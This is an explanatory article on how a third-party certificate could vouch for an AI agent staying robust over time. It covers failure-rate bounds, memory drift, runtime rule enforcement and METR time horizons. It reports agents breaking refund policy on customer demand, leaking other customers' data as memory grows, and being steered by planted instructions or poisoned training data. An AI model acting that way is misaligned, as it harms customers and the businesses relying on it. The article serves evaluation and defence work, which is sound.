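# Certifying that an AI agent stays robust over time: what a certificate would guarantee, how it would be audited, and who would rely on it

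## What a robustness certificate is and what time adds to it

A robustness certificate for an AI agent is a third party's signed statement that an identified system meets stated requirements within a given scope and period. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through software tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design as a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the outcome and repeat. Companies already use such agents to answer customers, process documents and write code.

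A retailer might want to buy a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders, applies the refund policy and can send money back without asking an employee. The agent would handle 10,000 conversations a day, or about 900,000 over the 90 days covered by the vendor's certificate. The retailer can try the agent for a week and read the test results, but it cannot observe week ten, by which time the vendor may have updated the model and some customers may have learned which stories get money out of the agent.

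In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through 26 simulated airline-service tasks in which the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke the rules far less often than the older ones.

### Test reports, audits, certificates and licences

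The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines the terms used in product certification, though sellers use "certified" loosely. It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure. If a laboratory runs the refund agent through 5,000 simulated conversations and counts three wrong refunds, the test report contains the method and the count, but not a judgement on whether three is acceptable.

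An audit is broader. The auditor gathers information and compares it with requirements set beforehand. For the refund agent, the auditor might check that the payment software blocks refunds above the limit, that the logs are complete, and that only named employees can edit the agent's instructions.

An attestation is a statement, based on a decision about the evidence, that the system fulfils the requirements. ISO/IEC call it a declaration when the vendor issues it, and a certification when the issuer is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the product. They still count an audit by an outside consultant as the vendor's own work if the vendor controls the consultant. So a buyer who reads "externally audited" in a brochure still has to ask who controlled the auditor and who signed the attestation.

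*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual order. Test and audit reports supply evidence, someone decides whether the evidence is good enough, an attestation such as a certificate follows, and surveillance (repeated checks after issue) supports its continuing validity. A test report needs no surveillance because it records what happened on the test days, and that doesn't change. A certificate covers a system still in use, so its issuer can suspend or withdraw it.

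A licence is permission to do something. The retailer in the example needs no licence to run its agent, and the certificate is only information that the retailer may or may not find persuasive. But Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose requiring online platforms to admit a certified agent acting for one of their users, while leaving them free to shut out an agent that lacks the certificate or stops complying with its terms. The certificate would then work much like a licence, and a vendor that lost it would lose access to platforms as well as reputation.

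None of these documents is a guarantee. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself create contractual or other legal guarantees. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents and discloses a commercial interest in doing so, submitted its *Response to Consultation* in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC writes there that neither certification nor a deployment-specific review should imply that a system is safe or move accountability away from the institution that runs it.

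### The parties

Seven parties appear in the arrangement:

- The **scheme owner** writes the requirements and the rules for checking them.
- The **auditor** gathers and judges the evidence.
- The **certifier** issues the certificate and can suspend or withdraw it.
- The **accreditor** examines the certifier or the auditor, not the agent, and attests that it is competent and impartial.
- The **vendor** builds and sells the agent, and in the running example brings the certificate to the sale.
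- The **enterprise buyer**, here the retailer, connects the agent to its own order records and payment system.
- The **insurer** takes a premium and agrees to cover some of the losses, perhaps on terms that depend on the certificate.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. ISO/IEC explicitly allow a scheme owner to also be an assessment body. Under AIUC-1, AIUC's private standard for agents, AIUC develops the standard, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate, while outside auditors assess the controls.

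The buyer's choices also affect the risk. AIUC distinguishes an agent from the agentic system in which it operates, meaning the agent together with everything that shapes its conduct: model, prompts, memory, tools, permissions, monitoring and human approvals. The retailer sets several of these. If it raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the risk changes even though the vendor's code stays the same. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under proper control. Carnahan and Phelps similarly argue that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not give confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

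### Robustness

An agent is robust if it keeps a stated property when its inputs, surroundings or attackers vary within stated limits. The word "robust" means little unless both the property and the limits are specified. For example, an agent may follow a refund policy when customers misspell words but abandon it when they write in another language.

Rabanser and colleagues turn the idea into a ratio. They measure how often an agent completes its tasks under normal conditions, measure again after changing something that should not matter, and divide the second figure by the first, capping the result at 1:

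robustness = min(success rate after the change ÷ normal success rate, 1)

The tests introduce faults in the tools, change data formats, and reword instructions without changing their meaning. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks as written and 72% of reworded ones scores 0.9 (72/80). Most of the models performed well despite faults and new formats, but their performance on reworded instructions varied a good deal.

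An agent that succeeds half the time under both conditions scores a perfect 1 for robustness on this ratio, even though it is too unreliable to handle payments. A useful certificate therefore has to state the level of performance as well as its stability. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study, which is sensible for measuring ordinary reliability, but it means their results don't show whether an agent that can pay out money would withstand an attack.

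### What time adds

An AI agent is temporally robust if it keeps a stated property for a stated period, through long runs, stored memory, system updates and changing conditions of use. The term has no settled meaning. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a language model's ability to handle questions that involve dates and periods. Control engineers use it in an older, narrower sense, for the largest timing shift a signal can bear while still meeting its specification, as in *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022). Neither measure shows whether an agent that pays refunds correctly in its first month will still do so in its second.

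Four sources of change can bring that about.

**Long runs.** Reid and colleagues note that language models lose track of a task over longer contexts, and that early errors in long plans compound over every later step. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of a mistake, a five-step conversation would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a sixty-step conversation about 45%. Real errors are not independent, and an agent can correct some of them, but a test of short conversations measures neither effect.

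**Stored memory.** Many agents keep notes from past sessions, and those notes affect later answers even when the model stays fixed. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated agents over 50 to 200 sessions with ten different memory systems. One simple system stores the whole history and searches it for relevant passages. Its accuracy on facts that had never changed and were still in the store fell 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50. The agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, which for the refund agent could mean another customer's order total. The researchers caution that their prompt discouraged the agent from declining, which may partly explain why it rarely did.

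Memory can also make an agent break rules when no attacker is involved. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of an office assistant's memory every 200 interactions, then tested the assistant with each snapshot on the same 40 requests and compared its replies with those of an agent that had no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only when the agent without memory had behaved safely. On simulated records from a medical practice and a university registrar, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while a design that favoured recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. The rise in violations as memory accumulated is a more useful finding than the rates themselves, which apply to the chosen requests and do not estimate how often an ordinary request goes wrong.

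**Changes to the model or tools.** The vendor may replace the model, or a payment provider may start expecting amounts in cents instead of dollars. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared each run with a matching run that kept the old one. In the worst case, a memory that periodically rewrites itself lost a further 64 percentage points of its stored facts, while systems that retrieve stored passages lost almost nothing. An update that is harmless in one agentic system can evidently do serious damage in another, so the retailer can't rely solely on a vendor's assurance that the new model is better.

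**Changes in users and attackers.** The people writing to a system can change even when the system doesn't. For example, gift returns rise in January, or someone posts a successful refund story on a forum and hundreds of people copy it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent with and without memory over 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering the months before its collapse. Violations mounted in both versions because the mail was growing in volume and sensitivity, but someone who saw only the rising total might have blamed the memory.

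A certificate should treat these sources differently. A laboratory can stage long conversations before the sale and fill the agent's memory with a simulated three months of work. It cannot test a model version that does not exist yet, so the practical options are to end or suspend the certificate when the model is updated, or to retest the agent then. New users and new attacks are harder still, because they may arrive without any event that could be named in advance, so somebody has to monitor for them. The slow effects of memory and of changing customers can both produce drift, an unintended change in behaviour over time that does not appear in any release note.

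### The form of a complete claim

A certificate that covers all this needs eight parts. *This system, in this operating envelope, keeps this property, failing at most at this rate, with this confidence, for this period, unless these events occur, and this party answers for it.*

The operating envelope is the set of tasks, tools, permissions, users and limits within which the certificate applies. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines this formally, with separate entries for the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must hold in every run and the regulations that bind its decisions. The events in the claim are mostly material changes, meaning changes to the system or its use large enough to require reassessment. AIUC's list includes a new model version, a new customer population and a serious near miss.

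The table shows the form completed for the refund agent, using invented figures, next to a certificate that reads only "robust, valid for 90 days".

| Part of the claim | The refund agent | What the vague certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, with its model, prompts, memory settings, refund tool and approval rules | Whether the certifier examined the retailer's set-up or the vendor's demonstration |
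| Operating envelope | Retail orders, customers writing in English, refunds up to $200, an employee's approval above that | Whether a $2,000 refund falls inside |
| Property | Every refund follows the written policy and reaches the right customer | Whether "robust" concerns refunds, privacy or uptime |
| Failure rate | At most 1 conversation in 10,000 with a wrong refund, in any week | How many failures count as normal |
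| Confidence | 95% | How much testing lies behind the figure |
| Period | 90 days from 1 March | Whether the tests imitated 90 days of use |
| Events | A new model, a changed refund tool or policy, a new country | What happens after an update in week three |
| Party that answers | The vendor repays wrong refunds beyond the limit, under its sales contract | Who pays |

The failure rate is the probability of a defined failure per conversation, task or hour of operation. At 1 in 10,000 conversations, the retailer should expect up to one wrong refund a day, or 90 over the period. The choice of unit matters because a vendor who advertises "99.9% accurate" might mean 99.9% of conversations, which allows 900 wrong refunds over the same period, or 99.9% of refunds, which allows 180 if one conversation in five ends in a refund.

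The words "in any week" also matter, because a limit on the 90-day average would permit 80 perfect days followed by ten days with nine wrong refunds each, which is the kind of late decline the buyer fears. A weekly limit rules that out, but weekly counts are noisier. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit would average seven wrong refunds a week and still produce ten or more in about one week in six. The contract has to specify whether the vendor is responsible for the underlying rate or for the count.

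The confidence level is the part most easily misread. The 95% means that if the agent's true failure rate had been above the limit, fewer than one test programme in twenty would have produced results this good. This applies only to the system as it was during the tests, in the kinds of conversation the testers chose. Extending the claim to day 90 requires a further argument that long runs, memory, updates and new users will not change the rate, or that somebody will notice if they do. The figure is also less informative about deliberate attackers, because one person who finds a phrase that works can use it a thousand times in an afternoon. A careful certifier would probably make a separate claim about them.

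People who accept this form still disagree about which parts a certifier can honestly fill in. The strictest think a certifier should sign only what someone can prove, such as a hard limit in the payment software. Others accept that agents will sometimes fail and want the certifier to sign a measured failure rate. A third group would certify the controls around the agent, which an auditor can inspect, and retest the agent on a schedule. A fourth would tie the certificate to one exact configuration and let it lapse when the system changes. The most sceptical think no certificate should promise more than its tests can show, even if that leaves the buyer with much less than 90 days of assurance.

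## First view: certify only what can be proved

People who hold the strictest view think a certifier should sign only statements that have been proved, even if the resulting certificate is short. Tests only sample the possible conversations, so an attacker can search for one that the sample missed. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tried.

The record of unproven defences in image recognition gives this view some support. Researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. They proposed many defences that held up against the attacks known at the time, but stronger attacks then broke most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, tried to escape that cycle with a mathematical guarantee.

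### A proof for image classifiers

Their method, randomized smoothing, starts from any image classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, has the classifier label all of them, and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two possible labels and the winner takes at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every picture within a distance R of the original:

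R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

Moving the picture by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier that gives the winning label a share p of the original cloud, and find the one that does worst on the moved cloud. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and the winning label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 1.0 cuts the share from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority. At 1.16 the share reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. The proof does not depend on the classifier's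 internal structure, so it applies to a network of any size.

Even this proof has a statistical step, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per picture, accepting at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. At a distance of 1.0, the 2019 method certified correct labels for 37% of the pictures tested, and the noise limited its ordinary accuracy to 57%.

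*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the sampling by using a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input. The certified distance then follows from how far the top label's score exceeds the next one. The largest version, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 1.0. That is about 8 percentage points more than earlier networks of the same type, but after years of work, a certificate with no statistical step still covers less than a quarter of the pictures at that distance.

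### From pixels to instructions

A certified radius is useful only if nearby inputs should get the same answer. This is mostly true of images, since a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but it isn't true of text. "Refund $20" and "refund $200" differ by one character but need different responses, while "I want my money back for the lamp" and "please reverse the charge on my last order" have few words in common and may be the same request.

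*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ways to measure how much two texts differ. Counting substituted tokens (the word fragments a model reads) ignores meaning. The usual alternative compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text, but different embedding models give different results about which texts are close, especially in specialised fields. An agent's outputs are hard to compare for the same reason, since many different sequences of actions can complete a task correctly, and one wrong digit in an otherwise correct sequence can send a payment to the wrong person.

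Recent work has mostly changed how the radius is measured. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to text and defines the radius as the number of words an attacker may change. This suits tasks such as sorting messages into categories, but it still treats changing an amount and changing a greeting as equally large changes.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) counts corrupted training examples instead. The method divides 50,000 training examples among 500 separately trained models and combines their choices of tool. Each bad example reaches only one model, so an attacker would need at least 249 of them, or 0.5% of the training data, to change the combined choice in the median test case. This guarantee applies to an agent, but it covers only which tool the agent picks, so a refund agent that correctly picks the refund tool can still enter the wrong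 amount.

Others look for guarantees about the action itself. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) offers a guarantee under stated assumptions, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it against a fully adaptive attacker on a live model. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, 2025) gives a statistical bound on the probability of correct tool choice rather than certifying a distance, an approach closer to the second view. None of this work provides a radius around an instruction within which an agent provably does the right thing.

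### Tolerance for delay

Control engineers have a measure of distance that carries over to agents because it is a distance in time. They write rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating when things must happen. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must fetch a workpiece within 10 minutes and return it within 20. A run either satisfies or breaks such a rule, and time-shift robustness measures how far the events could move in time before that result changed.

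Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, state the definition formally. Let χ(t) be +1 when a statement is true at time t and −1 when it is false. The tolerance for delay is then

θ⁻(t) = χ(t) × the largest τ ≥ 0 for which χ keeps the same value from t − τ to t

For two statements joined by "and", the rule takes the smaller of the two values. For "at some time within this interval", it takes the largest value in the interval.

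Suppose the retailer requires the agent to close every case within 24 hours, and one case closes at hour 20 and stays closed. At hour 24 the statement "the case is closed" has been true for four hours, which is the largest value in the interval, so θ⁻ = 4. This means the case could have closed up to four hours later and still met the deadline.

The tolerance can shrink when events move separately. Suppose the agent must also check the customer's identity before paying. It checks at hour 15, then pays and closes the case at hour 20. A four-hour delay is harmless if it affects both events equally, but if the check comes two and a half hours late and the payment two and a half hours early, they happen at the same moment and the check no longer comes first. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) defines a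 measure that allows for movement in both directions. In a worked example from *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals*, two signals tolerate a shift of 12 time units when they move together and only 3 when they move independently.

These margins describe a particular run. To secure a margin in advance, Rodionova and colleagues start from equations for how the controlled system moves and calculate the inputs that make the margin as large as possible. Nobody has such equations for a language model. Wang and colleagues don't need them because their controller learns by trial and error, but they aim for a high probability of keeping the margin, which is weaker than a proof. Time-shift robustness could still support a clause about response times in a certificate. It wouldn't show whether the refund was correct, since a case that closes at hour 20 after refunding the wrong customer has the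 same four-hour margin as one that refunds the right customer.

### Enforcing a rule while the agent runs

The most practical way to prove something about an agent is to verify the software around the language model rather than the model itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, judges that verifying a whole system containing a large language model in advance is currently impractical, and treats checks during operation as a complement. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues built a system of this kind, Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025).

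Take the rule "no refund before identity is checked". In Agent-C's rule language, a developer states that every call to the refund tool needs an earlier call to the identity tool, that the earlier call succeeded, and that the customer it found owns the order. In logical form:

for every refund at time t, there is an identity check at some t′ < t that succeeded and returned the owner of the order

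Agent-C then handles each action as follows:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a refund on a particular order. Nothing has happened yet.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rule needs, here the owner of the order, in the retailer's records.
3. It adds the proposed action to the history of the run and translates the history and the rule into logical formulas.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, determines whether the run could still end without breaking the rule.
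5. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the action and has the model try again. After a fixed number of failures it records an error and takes no action.

The proof follows the same steps. An empty history breaks no ordering rule, and Agent-C releases an action only if the history would still comply with that action added. So the agent never issues a refund without an identity check, however many actions it takes. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run ending in a state they call "End_safe" complies with all the rules.

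Runs can also end in an error state, which the theorem doesn't cover. This happens when a rule requires a further action, such as sending a confirmation email after every refund, and the model stops without taking it. Agent-C can block a forbidden action but can't make the model perform a required one. The identity rule holds even in those runs, because it depends only on earlier actions.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The table shows results with and without Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

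| Model and setting | Followed the policy | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The Agent-C paper also includes 17 retail scenarios in which the customer wants something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of them without Agent-C and in none with it. In a separate example, a customer who paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The model tried to issue the refund even though its instructions included the policy forbidding it.

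The theorem predicts perfect compliance, so the completion rates are more informative. Completion rates rose, probably because a blocked model often finds a permitted way to do the job. But the fully compliant airline agents still finished only about 43% of their tasks. The extra checking also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones break rules less often unaided. But Agent-C still suits a 90-day certificate because its proof makes no assumption about the model. A long conversation, errors in its memory or a replacement model may lead the agent to propose a refund without an identity check, but the software will still block it in week ten. Other groups have taken up the approach. *VIGIL* (2026) also checks the whole history of a run, with one solver query per decision. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that Amazon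 has added support for rules about the order of events, though it is unclear how Amazon's guards use them.

The proof assumes good records. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data while the agent runs, but at a busy retailer other processes change it all day. An employee might move an order to another account between the ownership check and the payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which examines attacks that plant instructions in emails and web pages, concludes that rules about history need trustworthy records of where each piece of data came from. If the log doesn't show whether an account number came from the customer's file or a stranger's email, no rule can treat the two differently.

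### Contracts between layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules like Agent-C's cover only one part of safe operation, because some of the relevant facts become available only later. Their example is a care-home robot with instructions to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. They propose three layers of checks:

- The **user layer** compares the plan with the instructions and policies before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan that leaves out the water.
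- The **operational layer** checks whether current conditions fall within the range for which somebody certified the robot. It would block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The **functional layer** controls movement from moment to moment. It would stop the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The guarantee of the user layer supplies the assumption of the operational layer, whose guarantee in turn supplies the assumption of the functional layer. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The probability that the whole system is safe is then

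P(safe) = p(user) × p(operational, given user) × p(functional, given both)

If a certifier knows only the three separate probabilities, it can still rely on a lower bound, which is their sum minus 2. Three layers that each work 99.9% of the time will all work together at least 99.7% of the time. For the refund agent, that would permit up to 30 failures in 10,000 conversations, but the sample certificate allows only one. The functional layer would add little to an agent that moves no machinery, so the claim that every agent needs exactly three layers looks stronger than the example supports.

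The formulas are proved, but the probabilities used in them must come from observation. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this and use "guarantee" to mean a bound on a probability. They argue that a yes-or-no certificate for a whole system makes little sense when the same instruction can produce different plans. They also point out that the steps of a run depend on one another, so the standard formulas for independent trials don't apply. When a vendor updates or replaces the model, they acknowledge that the structure of the contracts carries over but someone must estimate the probabilities again from new runs. The fourth view starts from this difficulty.

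They would like contracts that weaken gradually as conditions drift, instead of failing all at once. Such contracts require a measure of how much two behaviours differ, and Bensalem and colleagues report that none exists for the range of meanings a language model handles. The lack of such a measure also kept the certified radius from carrying over to instructions.

### What the proof leaves out

A run-time proof covers the written rule and the procedure that enforces it. Someone still has to check that the shipped code follows the procedure, that no tool offers a way around it, and that the rule matches the policy. For example, the retail policy in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their printed rule accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund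 tool checks who owns the card, a refund to somebody else's gift card would satisfy the rule but break the policy.

The proof doesn't cover harms that nobody wrote a rule about. Agent-C checks tool calls but not ordinary text, so the agent could promise a customer a refund that the retailer doesn't owe, or repeat a private detail it had legitimately looked up. A certifier could add rules for harms it foresees, but many of those harms, such as misleading a customer, are hard to state as conditions on a history of tool calls.

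The retailer's more common problem is likely to be refunds that are wrong but permitted by the rules. A customer passes the identity check, owns the order and asks for $180 back on the original card, saying the lamp arrived broken. The photograph shows a different lamp. The agent pays without breaking any rule, and the retailer loses $180. The certifier can't simply turn "at most 1 wrong refund in 10,000" into a rule. *SoK* notes that the simplest logics for run-time checks can't express rates over a period, although richer ones can. Even with a richer logic, the software would need a way to identify wrong refunds, which it could have used to block them.

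A defender of the view can accept all this and reply that buyers get more from a narrow promise that lasts than from a broad one that may lapse unnoticed. The retailer can absorb some undeserved refunds on lamps, but a phrase posted online that makes the agent send money to strangers could ruin it. A proof that refunds go only to the original card, only once and never above the price of the order removes most of the profit from such an attack. The retailer can also use that guarantee immediately, for example by letting the agent pay without an employee's approval when the rules limit the damage.

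The reply is convincing for losses that a rule can cap, but the cap may be high. If one conversation in five ends in a refund, the agent pays 2,000 refunds a day, and a limit of $200 each still permits $400,000 a day. A daily limit would help, provided the payment system enforces it in one place. If simultaneous conversations each check the running total separately, the agent could issue two refunds when only one fits under the limit. The limit also has to leave room for honest customers. If genuine refunds average $40, they total $80,000 a day, so the retailer might set the limit at $100,000. It would then know that refunds could not exceed $9 million over the 90 days, whatever the model did, but not how much of that money would go to people who should not have received it.

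## Second view: certify a measured failure rate

People who hold the second view would count how often the agent pays refunds it shouldn't. A tester runs the agent through many conversations, someone judges each result, and the certifier signs an upper limit on the failure rate.

Counting failures includes those that no rule describes in advance. No rule stopped the refund for the wrong lamp, but a reviewer who compares the photograph with the order can mark it as wrong afterwards. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works for agents built on closed models. The retailer can compare the agent's measured failure rate with the error rate of its own employees, whom it hired without proof that they would never make a mistake.

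### From clean tests to a bound

Suppose the agent fails in each conversation with an unknown probability p, independently of the other conversations. The chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean run would be unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

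The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the tests at 95% confidence. With 5,000 clean trials, the bound is 6 in 10,000, so the refund agent could still fail six times a day, or 540 times over the 90 days.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | The same number in live traffic |
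|---|---|---|
| At most 6 failures in 10,000 conversations | 5,000 | Half a day |
| At most 1 in 10,000, as in the sample certificate | 30,000 | 3 days |
| At most 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days |
| At most a 1% chance of any failure in 90 days | 270 million | 73 years |

The number in the last row is so large because it covers 900,000 conversations. For a 99% chance that all of them go well, each one's chance of failing can be at most about 1.1 in 100 million, and 3 divided by that rate is about 270 million.

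When some trials fail, testers usually use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For k failures in n trials, it is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With no failures, only one term remains and the equation reduces to the earlier one. At low rates the bound is about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. So three wrong refunds in 5,000 conversations give a measured rate of 6 in 10,000 but a bound of about 15.5 in 10,000. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that divides the 5% between an upper and a lower bound. This raises the upper bound for a run with no failures from 3/n to 3.7/n, so a certificate should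 state which version it uses.

These bounds protect the buyer, but a good vendor will often fail a short test. An agent whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and an agent at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. A test of 63,000 trials that allows two failures gives the buyer the same protection, and an agent at a tenth of the limit passes it 97% of the time.

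The tester has to fix both the number of trials and the number of versions the vendor may submit beforehand. If a vendor submits 20 versions whose true failure rates are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in choosing among instructions for a guardrail, a filter that blocks malicious requests, by dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the permitted error for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, which doubles the clean trials each one needs from 30,000 to 60,000.

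That correction works only if the candidates exist before the test. A developer who sees which attacks got through can rewrite the instructions to block them, and the next result on the same data will look better than it should. Jawad and colleagues therefore have a second method that releases only coarse results from the reserved data while the developer keeps rewriting. An auditor who gives the vendor a full list of failed conversations needs new conversations for the next attempt.

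### Survival over time

A count of conversations suits an agent that handles many short cases. For an agent that works through one long task, the buyer also wants to know how long it is likely to go without a failure. Engineers describe this with a survival curve, S(t), the probability that no failure has occurred by time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate of failure at time t among systems that have survived until then. The two are related by

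S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If the hazard is a constant λ, the curve is S(t) = e^(−λt). A refund agent exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 has a hazard of one failure a day. It has a 37% chance of getting through a day without a wrong refund, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a week.

The best-known measurements of how AI models cope with long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates them. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. A buyer would want a much higher success rate than half. Under a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate q is

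t(q) = t(50%) × ln(1/q) ÷ ln 2

At 99%, the 27 hours shrink to about 23 minutes. At 99.99%, which matches the sample certificate's failure rate of 1 in 10,000, they shrink to 14 seconds.

These hours measure how long a skilled person would need for the task. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people whose times it uses as professionals with about five years of experience on average, working on self-contained and well-specified tasks. An agent may finish such a task much faster than they do, so the retailer can't use the 23 minutes to decide how often to check on its agent.

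METR also measures competence, whereas a certificate for the refund agent concerns whether it follows rules. An agent that gives up without changing anything fails METR's test but costs no customer any money. An agent that ignores a rule to finish the task could pass if the automatic scorer checks only the result.

The assumption of a constant hazard is itself doubtful. It implies that a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found it was about a fifth. Models evidently fail short tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, even though the 50% horizon fell from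 12 hours to 9.

The choice of curve matters a great deal at high success rates. METR's standard formula is

t(q) = t(50%) × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the fivefold gap from 2025 still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 8 minutes at 99%. A Weibull curve, which lets the hazard fall as time passes, gives about 4 minutes. When METR tested how well various curves predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation, these two did about equally well, so the data do not settle which answer is better. METR also tried a curve with a 0.5% chance of failure on every task, however easy. On that assumption no task is short enough for 99.9% success.

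*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives another reason not to put any of these figures in a certificate. It reanalyses METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. The estimates of 23, 8 and 4 minutes all fall within that range. The conversion still shows that a model can have a long horizon at 50% reliability and a very short one at the reliability a buyer needs.

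### Bounds on real models

Yeon applied the Clopper-Pearson method to the step in which an agent chooses a tool. The agent starts with a pool of 300 tools. A search program shortlists the ten that best match the request, and the language model picks one. Another model then adds five misleading tools in each of ten rounds, adapting them to the agent's previous choice. Some carry labels such as "[official]" but do nothing useful, while others are near copies that push the right tool off the shortlist. A trial counts as a success only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round. Each bound is calculated from 1,000 trials.

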